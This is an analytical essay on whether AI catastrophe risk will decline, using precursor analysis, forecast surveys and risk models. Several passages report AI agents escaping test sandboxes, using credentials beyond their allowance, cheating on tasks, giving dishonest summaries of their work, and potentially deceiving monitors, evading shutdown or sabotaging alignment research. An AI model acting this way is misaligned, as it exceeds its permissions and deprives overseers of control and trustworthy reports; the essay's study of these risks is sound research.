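Events that leave survivors are more informative. Ćirković and colleagues note that extrapolating from smaller impacts can reduce the bias in the crater record. Engineers use a more developed version of this idea, called precursor analysis, for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their frequency directly.

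The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, such as a failed pump or a loss of outside power, its analysts ask what else would have had to fail before the core was damaged, and how likely that was. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least one in a thousand. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate:

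accident rate ≈ (sum of the chances that the remaining barriers fail) / (years of operation)

Suppose a group of reactors has run for a total of 1,000 reactor-years without core damage. It has had twenty minor events, each with a one in 10,000 chance of core damage, and one serious event with a one in 100 chance. These chances add up to 0.002 + 0.01, or 0.012. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate of 0.0012 percent per reactor-year. The upper bound based only on the years without core damage would be 0.3 percent, 250 times higher. Most of the estimate comes from the serious event, which a simple count would treat as just one of twenty-one events.

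The same method could in principle show whether AI risk is falling. Suppose that AI agents escape from a test environment ten times in one year, and that each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past every later safeguard. The expected number of catastrophes that year is 0.01. If five years later there are forty escapes a year, but each has only a one in 10,000 chance, the expected number is 0.004. The risk has fallen by 60 percent even though there are four times as many escapes. If there were instead only five escapes, each with a one in 100 chance, the expected number would be 0.05, five times the original risk.

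Those chances are hard to estimate. Reactor engineers know which valves and generators stand between a fault and a meltdown, and have long records of how often each one fails. When an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, nobody has a tested account of what else would have to happen before control was irreversibly lost. The safeguards are also not independent. A system able to deceive the people who monitor it may also be able to deceive those who would shut it down, in which case multiplying separate failure rates would make the danger look much too small. The estimates also go out of date quickly, because the next model may get past safeguards that stopped the current one.

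Precursor analysis also misses any route to catastrophe that gives no warning. If a misaligned system would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, there would be no precursors to observe before then. Even for nuclear reactors and nuclear forces, which have had decades of near misses, analysts still disagree about how close the worst ones came to catastrophe.

### Why incident counts mislead

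Published figures on AI failures are mostly raw counts, with no estimate of how close the events came to something worse. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, largely from the press. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023.

The number of reported AI incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often it fails per use, and the share of failures that people report. If reported incidents rose by 56 percent in a year when use tripled and the share reported stayed the same, the failure rate per use would have fallen by almost half. If use stayed the same but journalists became twice as likely to report a failure, the same 56 percent rise would mean that the true number of failures had fallen by about a fifth. Counts can also drop because journalists no longer consider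 AI failures newsworthy.

Dividing by use doesn't fully solve the problem either. The failure rate per task matters to a customer, but the hazard to humanity depends on the total number of dangerous failures. If AI systems become ten times more reliable and people give them a hundred times as many tasks, there are ten times as many failures. Most entries in such a database, such as a faked video of a politician or a chatbot's bad advice, also have little in common with the chain of events that would cause an existential catastrophe. A useful series would count only serious precursors, such as attempts to avoid shutdown or copy a model's weights, and would record how hard people were looking for them.

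### Turning forecasts into hazard rates

Forecasters can weigh incidents, arguments and quiet years together. They usually report cumulative figures, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100, and these can only go up as the date moves later. To see whether forecasters expect the danger to fall, one has to convert the figures. If F₁ is the chance of catastrophe by one date and F₂ is the chance by another date n years later, the average hazard between them is

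ln[(1 − F₁) / (1 − F₂)] / n

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them. One question asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar reports that AI experts' median forecasts were 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100, while superforecasters' were 0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent.

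The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and asked it a similar question in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the medians are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent by the same years.

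The table shows all four sets of medians converted to average yearly hazards. The first period runs from the survey date to the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

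The hazard falls after 2050 in every row, but never by much more than half. In the rapid scenario, the hazard for the second half of the century is still about 10 percent per century, roughly a hundred times Thorstad's 0.1 percent. The two figures measure different things, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would usually not be existential. The shape of the decline matters more here, and it is gradual, whereas the time of perils hypothesis predicts a sharp drop.

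The forecasts also disagree about whether the risk falls after 2050. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000, which is much closer to an existential catastrophe. Experts gave 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100, so their implied hazard again falls slightly after 2050, from about 0.054 to 0.039 percent a year. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.38 percent, so their implied hazard rises nearly fivefold after 2050, from 0.0015 to 0.007 percent a year.

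Forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked against outcomes, so the organisers asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar reports that the best scorers tended to give lower risks. Their implied hazards also rise over time. The top fifth of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.5 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100, so their hazard roughly doubles after 2050. The hazard for the top fifth of superforecasters rises slightly too. These groups had only 5 experts and 16 superforecasters, and skill at predicting other forecasters' answers may have little to do with accuracy about 2100. Still, the decline is not a robust finding, because it disappears among the best-scoring participants.

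The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of something more like a precursor, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62 percent likely by 2050 and gave even odds that, if it happened by then, it would happen by 2035. Together, these figures imply a hazard of about 4 percent a year both before and after 2035, so the experts do not seem to expect disasters of this size to become rarer in the next few decades. Some forecasters, explaining their estimates for a much larger catastrophe, said that warning events would lead governments to impose protections before the death toll could reach a tenth of humanity.

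### What the medians hide

These curves come from median forecasts, and the median for one date may come from a different person than the median for the next, so the calculated hazard may not match what any participant believes. Medians also don't add up as probabilities should, which makes small changes in slope hard to interpret.

Even if a single forecaster were perfectly consistent, we could not tell from their cumulative figures whether they expected the hazard to fall, because very different beliefs can produce the same figures. The experts gave 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. Someone would give about the same figures if they thought there was a 16 percent chance that AI brings a constant hazard of 1.9 percent a year from 2030 onwards, and an 84 percent chance that it brings no danger. Their implied hazard would fall after 2050 only because each further year of survival makes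 the dangerous possibility less likely. They would not expect the hazard itself to fall.

Suppose someone thinks the arrival of AGI carries a one-time 18 percent chance of catastrophe, with no danger before or after. If they put the chance of AGI at 28 percent by 2050 and two in three by 2100, they would also forecast a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. This person holds the time of perils hypothesis in its purest form, but their forecast spreads the risk over the whole century because they are unsure when AGI will arrive.

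The published figures cannot distinguish these two people. A better question would fix the date AGI arrives and ask about the danger in each decade that follows. A survey after the tournament came close, asking participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The median expert said 6 and 7 percent, and the median superforecaster said 1 and 3 percent. The experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.01 percent a year in the twenty-second century, at least seven times lower than the average before 2100, but still about 1 percent over the century. The superforecasters' figures imply twice as much risk in the twenty-second century as in the entire period before it. However, only 23 experts answered, and the question did not require AI to be the cause of the extinction.

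The 2026 scenarios partly deal with the arrival date by fixing the state of AI in 2030. Combining them into one forecast requires the probability of each, which the panel has not quite supplied. A figure of 23 percent for rapid progress appeared in an earlier report, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be reworded after a reader objected. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to describing the world, which is different from giving the scenario a 23 percent chance of coming true.

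All the questions about deaths also leave out catastrophes that kill few people, such as a permanent concentration of power. The 2026 panel did make a forecast related to that danger. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

### Two groups that disagreed

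The largest gap in the 2022 tournament was between the experts and the superforecasters. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together some of the people who disagreed most. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, including nine superforecasters, took part in an eight-week study in April and May 2023. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. The institute found that neither side had moved much towards the other, although each could summarise the other's arguments well.

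The concerned group had started at 25 percent. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six believed the world had become safer because policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another member's estimate changed because they had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, not because the world had changed.

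The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about the chance that, at any time in the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad on average. The concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. The table shows when they expected this to happen, with the implied yearly hazard in brackets.

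| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% (0.56%) | 7.6% (0.10%) |
| 2100–2200 | 3% (0.05%) | 12% (0.14%) |
| 2200–3023 | 1% (0.002%) | 20% (0.03%) |

(The sceptics' three medians add up to almost 40 percent, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30, which shows how badly medians can fit together.)

The concerned group's forecast matches the time of perils hypothesis: its hazard falls almost 300-fold, about as much as Thorstad's argument requires. The sceptics' hazard rises in the next century and then drops to about a third of its present level. Much of the difference may be about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. If each sceptic expects a dangerous transition but they disagree by centuries about its date, their combined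 forecast would show a low, roughly constant hazard over a long period.

The concerned group's forecast of a steep decline in risk shows what eleven people believe, and the organisers chose them because they were already worried about AI. Like the sceptics, they had no data from after the transition, so their forecast is only as good as the arguments for expecting the danger to end.

### The tests they chose

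The participants also looked for questions, mostly due to resolve by 2030, whose answers should change people's minds about the risk. Many questions about AI capabilities turned out to be weak tests. One asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, or one of the then unsolved problems on the Hilbert or Millennium Prize lists, by 2030. The concerned group put the chance at 10 percent and the sceptics put it at 20 percent. The concerned group said their estimate of the risk would be 20 percent if the answer was yes and about 24 percent if it was no, while the sceptics' estimate would hardly change.

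The best shared test was about dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire resources effectively
- avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild"

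A yes required evaluators to demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or in a close simulation. The concerned group gave this a 25 percent chance, and the sceptics gave it 1 percent. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, while a no would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25 to about 23 percent. This was the most useful question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but it would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair's estimates.

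As of December 2026, the answer is not clearly yes. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and evade shutdown. The agents that broke into outside systems that year acquired some resources without permission, but a break-in does not establish the other two abilities. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July, and gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a finding that the models could survive on their own against human opposition. With four years left, the 1 percent probability that sceptics gave in 2023 now looks too low.

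Some concerned participants said a yes would worry them more, because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others said it would reassure them a little, because the evaluators would have caught the danger in time. Either way, the test is about how far the hazard has risen, and it gives little evidence about whether the hazard will fall again.

The closest question Rosenberg and colleagues asked was how participants would revise their estimates if world output grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, which would probably mean that very capable AI was in wide use. Ten of the 22 said the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would then be higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Those who expected lower risk argued that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and one concerned participant reasoned that humanity would by then have lived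 through the arrival of superintelligence. Those who expected higher risk thought the growth would be a sign that the dangerous systems had arrived.

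## Why might surviving the arrival of very capable AI end the danger?

Anyone who expects AI risk to fall steeply, as the concerned group of forecasters did, needs to explain why it would. Writers on the subject most often say that AI itself would cause the fall. They argue that the danger comes from building very capable systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy. If the first such systems turn out to be trustworthy anyway, people can use them to remove the remaining danger from AI and from most other threats.

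### Shulman's seven reasons

Carl Shulman gave a compact version of this argument in a 2022 comment, which the EA Forum reproduces in its entry on the time of perils. He gave seven reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation will stop dangerous pathogens.
- Advanced technology will let countries that stay out of a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter.
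- Local production will shorten supply chains, so that industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive local disasters.
- Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, along with many other threats.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable. For example, the same AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Most of these concern nature, disease and war. They would also limit some misuse of AI, since a sensor that detects a natural pathogen could detect an engineered one. They would do little against an AI system that had already taken over the sensors. The argument for loss of control depends instead on aligned AI blocking misaligned AI and on technology that makes good policies last.

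Shulman expects the world to keep "bouncing around" until it reaches a stable situation. But extinction and permanent dictatorship would be stable too, so it matters which stable situation comes first. If each century brings a 10 percent chance of lasting safety and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, humanity has about a two in three chance of ending up safe. On this argument, safety can come slowly as long as it is more likely than the equally permanent bad outcomes.

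Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lasting safe state. He estimates that the risk in that state would be about one in a million per century, a thousand times lower than the 0.1 percent that Thorstad's pessimist needs.

### AI systems that align their successors

AI could end the danger by taking over the work of making AI safe. Developers would first build a system about as good as the best human researchers and establish that it pursues the goals they intended. That system would then do most of the work of designing, training and testing a more capable one, which could do the same job better for the one after it.

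Suppose each generation has an independent 1 percent chance of going irreversibly wrong. Over 50 generations, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If the first generation has a 5 percent chance and that chance halves with each generation, the total never exceeds about 10 percent, however many generations follow. The table compares these two cases with two others in which the failure rate falls more slowly.

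| Chance of failure in each generation | Total after 10 | Total after 50 | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 10% | 39% | 100% |
| 5%, halving each time | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5%, falling by a tenth each time | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 14% | 20% | 100% |

Even ten successes in a row therefore do not end the danger. It ends only if the failure rate keeps falling fast enough for the total risk to stay small, or if developers stop building new generations of AI.

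The failure rate may shrink because safety knowledge accumulates and each new system has a more skilled overseer than the last. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects a burst of safety progress once systems that are ready to become AGI exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like. But he expects the easier problems to be solved after perhaps a year or so, with progress then slowing until only fundamental research is left. Such a burst would help with one dangerous transition, but it is not a reason to expect the failure rate to keep halving.

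The systems under test also become more capable, and so better at hiding flaws. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is partly to delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage that research and align the next model to themselves. If that happened, the chain of models might look like a success even though its goals were wrong, because each model would faithfully pass them on to the next.

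Treating the failures as independent may overstate the chain's total risk. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that developers have a method that works for every generation, and a 1 percent chance that their method fails immediately. The total risk is then 1 percent, not 39 percent. Because the risk depends on whether the method works at all, the first few generations would provide real evidence about the rest, though much less if the method could fail without anyone noticing.

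### More labour for safety and defence

Trustworthy AI could also help by doing far more work than people can. Once developers have one competent and honest system, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. The copies could look for flaws in other AI systems, repair vulnerable software, design vaccines and advise governments.

In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shulman used COVID-19 to show how valuable advice from AI might be. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, and he argued that it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent one like it. AI advisers that officials trusted could have warned leaders early how a local outbreak might hurt them and pointed out what was delaying tests and vaccines. He thinks such advice could eventually make societies robust even to engineered pandemics.

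The advice is useful only if people have good reason to trust it. Shulman gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives an answer that favours OpenAI. So with the extra labour, people still have to establish that a system is trustworthy.

Help from aligned AI also has to arrive in time. Shulman thinks it could make an enormous difference whether developers have two years or two months for some alignment tasks during the takeoff. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* asks more generally which problems people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve. They can't leave it decisions that are hard to reverse and have to be made before it exists.

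Developers can use the same labour to build stronger systems faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When safety research becomes more productive in this model, the companies speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

### Blocking dangerous projects

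Even if a company aligns all its own systems, a careless competitor could still build a misaligned one, so ending the danger also requires someone to prevent that. In this version of the argument, a country, company or coalition obtains trustworthy AI first and uses it to build a large lead in industry, intelligence and security. It then finds and stops any project that might produce a dangerous rival. MIRI originally planned a minimal form of this, using an AGI that could do only what was needed to end the acute risk period.

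Shulman argues that blocking a rogue AI becomes easier once aligned AI is widespread. At present, a rogue system could multiply quickly because most of the available energy and materials are unused. Once aligned systems are using those resources, a new rogue system would be vastly outnumbered and have little room to grow. States already have a near-monopoly on force within their borders, and they could jointly build and inspect AI systems to enforce treaties between them.

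This is a good answer to the threat of a lone rogue system, but a much weaker one to a flaw that the defenders share. If trillions of copies of one system protect the world, any hidden flaw in the system is in every copy, and outnumbering the enemy does not help. Using several independently designed systems would reduce this problem, but each design would then need to be trustworthy.

Whoever can block every dangerous project could also abuse that power. A ruler who can find and shut down any AI laboratory in the world can probably do the same to any opposition, so this route may replace one existential risk with another.

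### Do all the premises have to be true?

In *Charting the precipice* (2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, David Bernard tried to list every premise the argument depends on. He arrived at 18, in four groups.

- **The risk is high now (six premises).** It will be feasible to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, and companies will have strong incentives to deploy them. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. Some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of these will permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are serious but will not kill everyone first.
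- **Aligned AI brings the risk down (five).** It can solve the other existential risks, it eliminates the risk from misaligned AI, and it stays aligned indefinitely. No bad actor ever controls it, and there are no unknown dangers that it fails to handle.
- **The future is long and good (five).** Aligned AI produces a lot of value, human lives are good, animal lives are not too bad, digital minds matter and fare well enough, and humanity does not meet aliens.
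- **Morality gives this future great weight (two).** The value of separate lives adds up, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

Bernard concludes that a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. Anyone who relied on it alone to justify work on existential risk would have to be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1 percent. In a footnote, he calculates that if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, the conclusion has a 0.00038 percent chance of being true when each premise has a 50 percent chance, and a 0.56 percent chance when each has a 75 percent chance.

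We can learn little from these figures about whether AI risk will fall, because Bernard was testing a more ambitious claim, that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else. The suffering of farm animals matters to that claim but has no effect on the hazard rate. The premises in the first group explain why the risk is high now. If they are false, the risk may be low throughout. Only the five premises about aligned AI directly concern whether the risk will fall. If they are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. If each has a 75 percent chance, it is about 24 percent.

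The five premises are also not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that safety methods carry over well from one generation of AI to the next, and that each premise is 90 percent likely if they do and 10 percent likely if they don't. Each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30 percent, compared with about 3 percent if they were independent. Bernard acknowledges that the premises are correlated and that his calculation is open to the "multiple stage fallacy", which is the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps and hedging on each one without asking how likely it is if the earlier steps have succeeded.

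But Rethink Priorities notes that developers may have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, and so less able to deal with other dangers. The argument also depends on whoever controls aligned AI choosing to use it to reduce risk, which the list omits.

Several of the premises are stricter than they need to be. Risk can fall a long way even if a criminal occasionally gets hold of an aligned system, provided that other systems can contain the damage. The hypothesis requires only that the total hazard be small. Low credence in Bernard's full argument is therefore reasonable, but risk could fall even if some of the premises are false, so multiplying their probabilities together does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that risk falls.

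### Lasting safety and postponed danger

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity could still be here in a few thousand years. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries (oversight).

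Only one of the four defences has to work. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is 66 percent. A defence counts as working only if it lasts for the whole period of several thousand years. A ban with a 90 percent chance of surviving each century has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten centuries.

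A technical plateau would provide lasting safety if the barrier were permanent. A shortage of training data, or the need for a new architecture, would only delay the danger. Cappelen and colleagues point out that such obstacles are better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia.

A ban also postpones the danger unless people keep enforcing it. The philosophers think accidents are one likely cause of a ban. In their example, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes and research continues. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same tool and destroys humanity. By preventing the first disaster, the tool also removed the warning that might have led to a ban.

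Alignment can be temporary too. Suppose a powerful AI system has no interest in people and leaves the Earth. AI companies would then try to build another one that they could use. A harmless system therefore doesn't end the danger unless it also makes its successors safe or prevents others from building dangerous ones. In another scenario, AI systems take over the world's governments but otherwise let people flourish. Cappelen and colleagues count this as survival, but it is an existential catastrophe if the definition includes irreversible loss of control.

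They also doubt that oversight would save humanity. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or an off switch, and would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities would sometimes outpace them. They expect that enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy humanity.

That conclusion fails if the dangerous periods become rarer or milder fast enough. In the chain where the failure rate halves with each period, the total risk is only 10 percent, even if the periods never end. Their point about incentives is harder to answer. When a system is safe, developers have a reason to give up a little control in exchange for a lot more power. If they trade away each gain in safety like this, nothing would make the failure rate keep falling.

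### Models that stop counting

Gan's recent models of AI development include a large fall in risk, but it is an assumption and not a result. His hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best AI system, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. At the usual level of effort, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

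In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk for an 18-month takeoff at full speed. Gan examines a policy under which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule after a delay. By then the company has many more computers, so development needs a smaller share of them and the rest can continue with safety research. The policy must keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and delay no milestone by more than a year. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to meet both limits, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe remains.

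All of these figures cover risk only up to the end of the takeoff. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan states that he counts hazard only during the takeoff because the 75 percent figure does. He therefore assumes that the danger ends there, for example because a highly capable AI that people still control can help align its successors. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), he also assumes that capability stays at its final level after the takeoff, so nobody trains a stronger AI.

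The assumed drop is very large. With the parameters published in *Prizes*, the state hazard at the end of a full-speed takeoff is about 0.6 a month. If the final system stayed in use for another month at that rate, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be over 40 percent, whereas in the model it is zero.

Even a small leftover hazard would greatly increase the risk under the slower policy. An 8 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.083. A further 0.1 percent a month for 50 years would add 0.6, raising the chance of catastrophe to about 50 percent. At full speed, the chance would rise from 75 to 86 percent. The slower policy would still be worthwhile, because it makes survival almost four times as likely, but it would no longer make humanity safe.

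A leftover hazard of 0.1 percent a month would be low by the standards of current proposals. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example of a legal limit, that each company should cause less than 1 percent existential risk a month. That level of risk might be tolerable for a year or two, but a single company that stayed at the limit for 50 years would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

The leftover hazard might also shrink. If safety knowledge kept growing at Gan's usual rate and nobody built a stronger system, a hazard of 0.1 percent a month would halve every eight months. It would add only about 1.2 percent to the total risk over all future time. So whether the danger lasts depends largely on whether capability stops rising and on how much protection safety research provides.

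### How much risk does safety research remove?

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. He fitted his own figure to a guess by the AI Futures Project. With that figure, the risk at full speed is 75 percent, but it would be 86 percent if research were three-quarters as productive as he assumes, and 32 percent if it were twice as productive.

This seems very hard to measure directly. Researchers can count the flaws they fix and record how often a system misbehaves in tests before and after a new type of training. To estimate the hazard from those results, they would need to know how much of the danger comes from the flaws they can find. A method that removed 90 percent of observed misbehaviour might remove most of the hazard, or almost none if the dangerous systems are the ones that behave well in tests.

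Current disagreements about policy often depend on this unknown number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to speed up their work. A short delay might be enough to get through the dangerous period if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, the delay would have to last much longer than any one country's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

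### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom builds a similar fall in risk into his model, but his aim is to work out when superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die before long without the operation and may die during it, but can expect many more years if they survive.

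In his simplest case, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

All of the AI risk in this calculation comes from the launch. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help counter other threats, such as war and new bioweapons. If AI still posed a hazard of 0.1 percent a month after the launch, life expectancy from then on would be about 79 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable launch risk would fall from 97 to 49 percent. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year would lower the acceptable launch risk only to 93 percent.

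His conclusion can therefore hold at a much higher post-peril risk than the longtermist argument can. Someone who cares only about people alive today compares that risk with ordinary mortality, which is about 2.5 percent a year in his example. Thorstad's pessimist, who counts on a future of many thousands of years, needs the risk to be about 0.001 percent a year or less.

Bostrom acknowledges that AI may be deployed gradually rather than launched at a single moment, and he expects the main considerations to carry over. They do if the process has an end. But if each new generation of AI carries its own risk of human extinction, humanity's chances of survival depend on how many more generations follow and whether developers keep getting better at making them safe.

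## Are AI systems becoming safer as they become more capable?

There is some evidence on whether developers are getting better at making AI safe, because companies put each new model through similar tests and publish many of the results. But a model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor may still add more to the hazard. The hazard from AI failures is roughly the product of three quantities:

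hazard = (opportunities for a serious failure) × (chance of failure each time) × (chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe)

Suppose the rate of serious failures by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, drops tenfold while use grows twentyfold. The number of serious failures then doubles. If greater capability also makes each failure three times as likely to become a catastrophe, the hazard rises sixfold. Developers would have to cut the failure rate more than sixtyfold to reduce the hazard.

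### Misbehaviour in tests

Most published tests measure the chance of failure, and on several of them it has dropped sharply. The clearest comparisons come from Anthropic, which publishes a "system card" of test results with each new Claude model. In one test, the company put models in a sandbox, or closed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened with flaws a model could exploit. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.3 and 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Weaker skills probably don't explain the improvement, since Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is also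 better at finding software vulnerabilities.

Two other tests show improvements of similar size. One measured how often models cheated on tasks done through a computer's graphical interface after being told not to. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 3.8 percent for that model, compared with 31.6 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20.6 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The other measured how often models gave dishonest summaries of their finished coding work. The rate was 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a business blog.

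Good behaviour on one test did not guarantee good behaviour on another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model summarised its coding honestly about 95 percent of the time but reached outside its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios.

New models do not improve on their predecessors in every respect. Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit, which for Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did better on this audit than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when acting as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious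 requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Evidence from other developers is thinner. METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), lists 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and reports that 16 percent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. These figures are a useful baseline, but METR would have to repeat the study with later models to show a trend.

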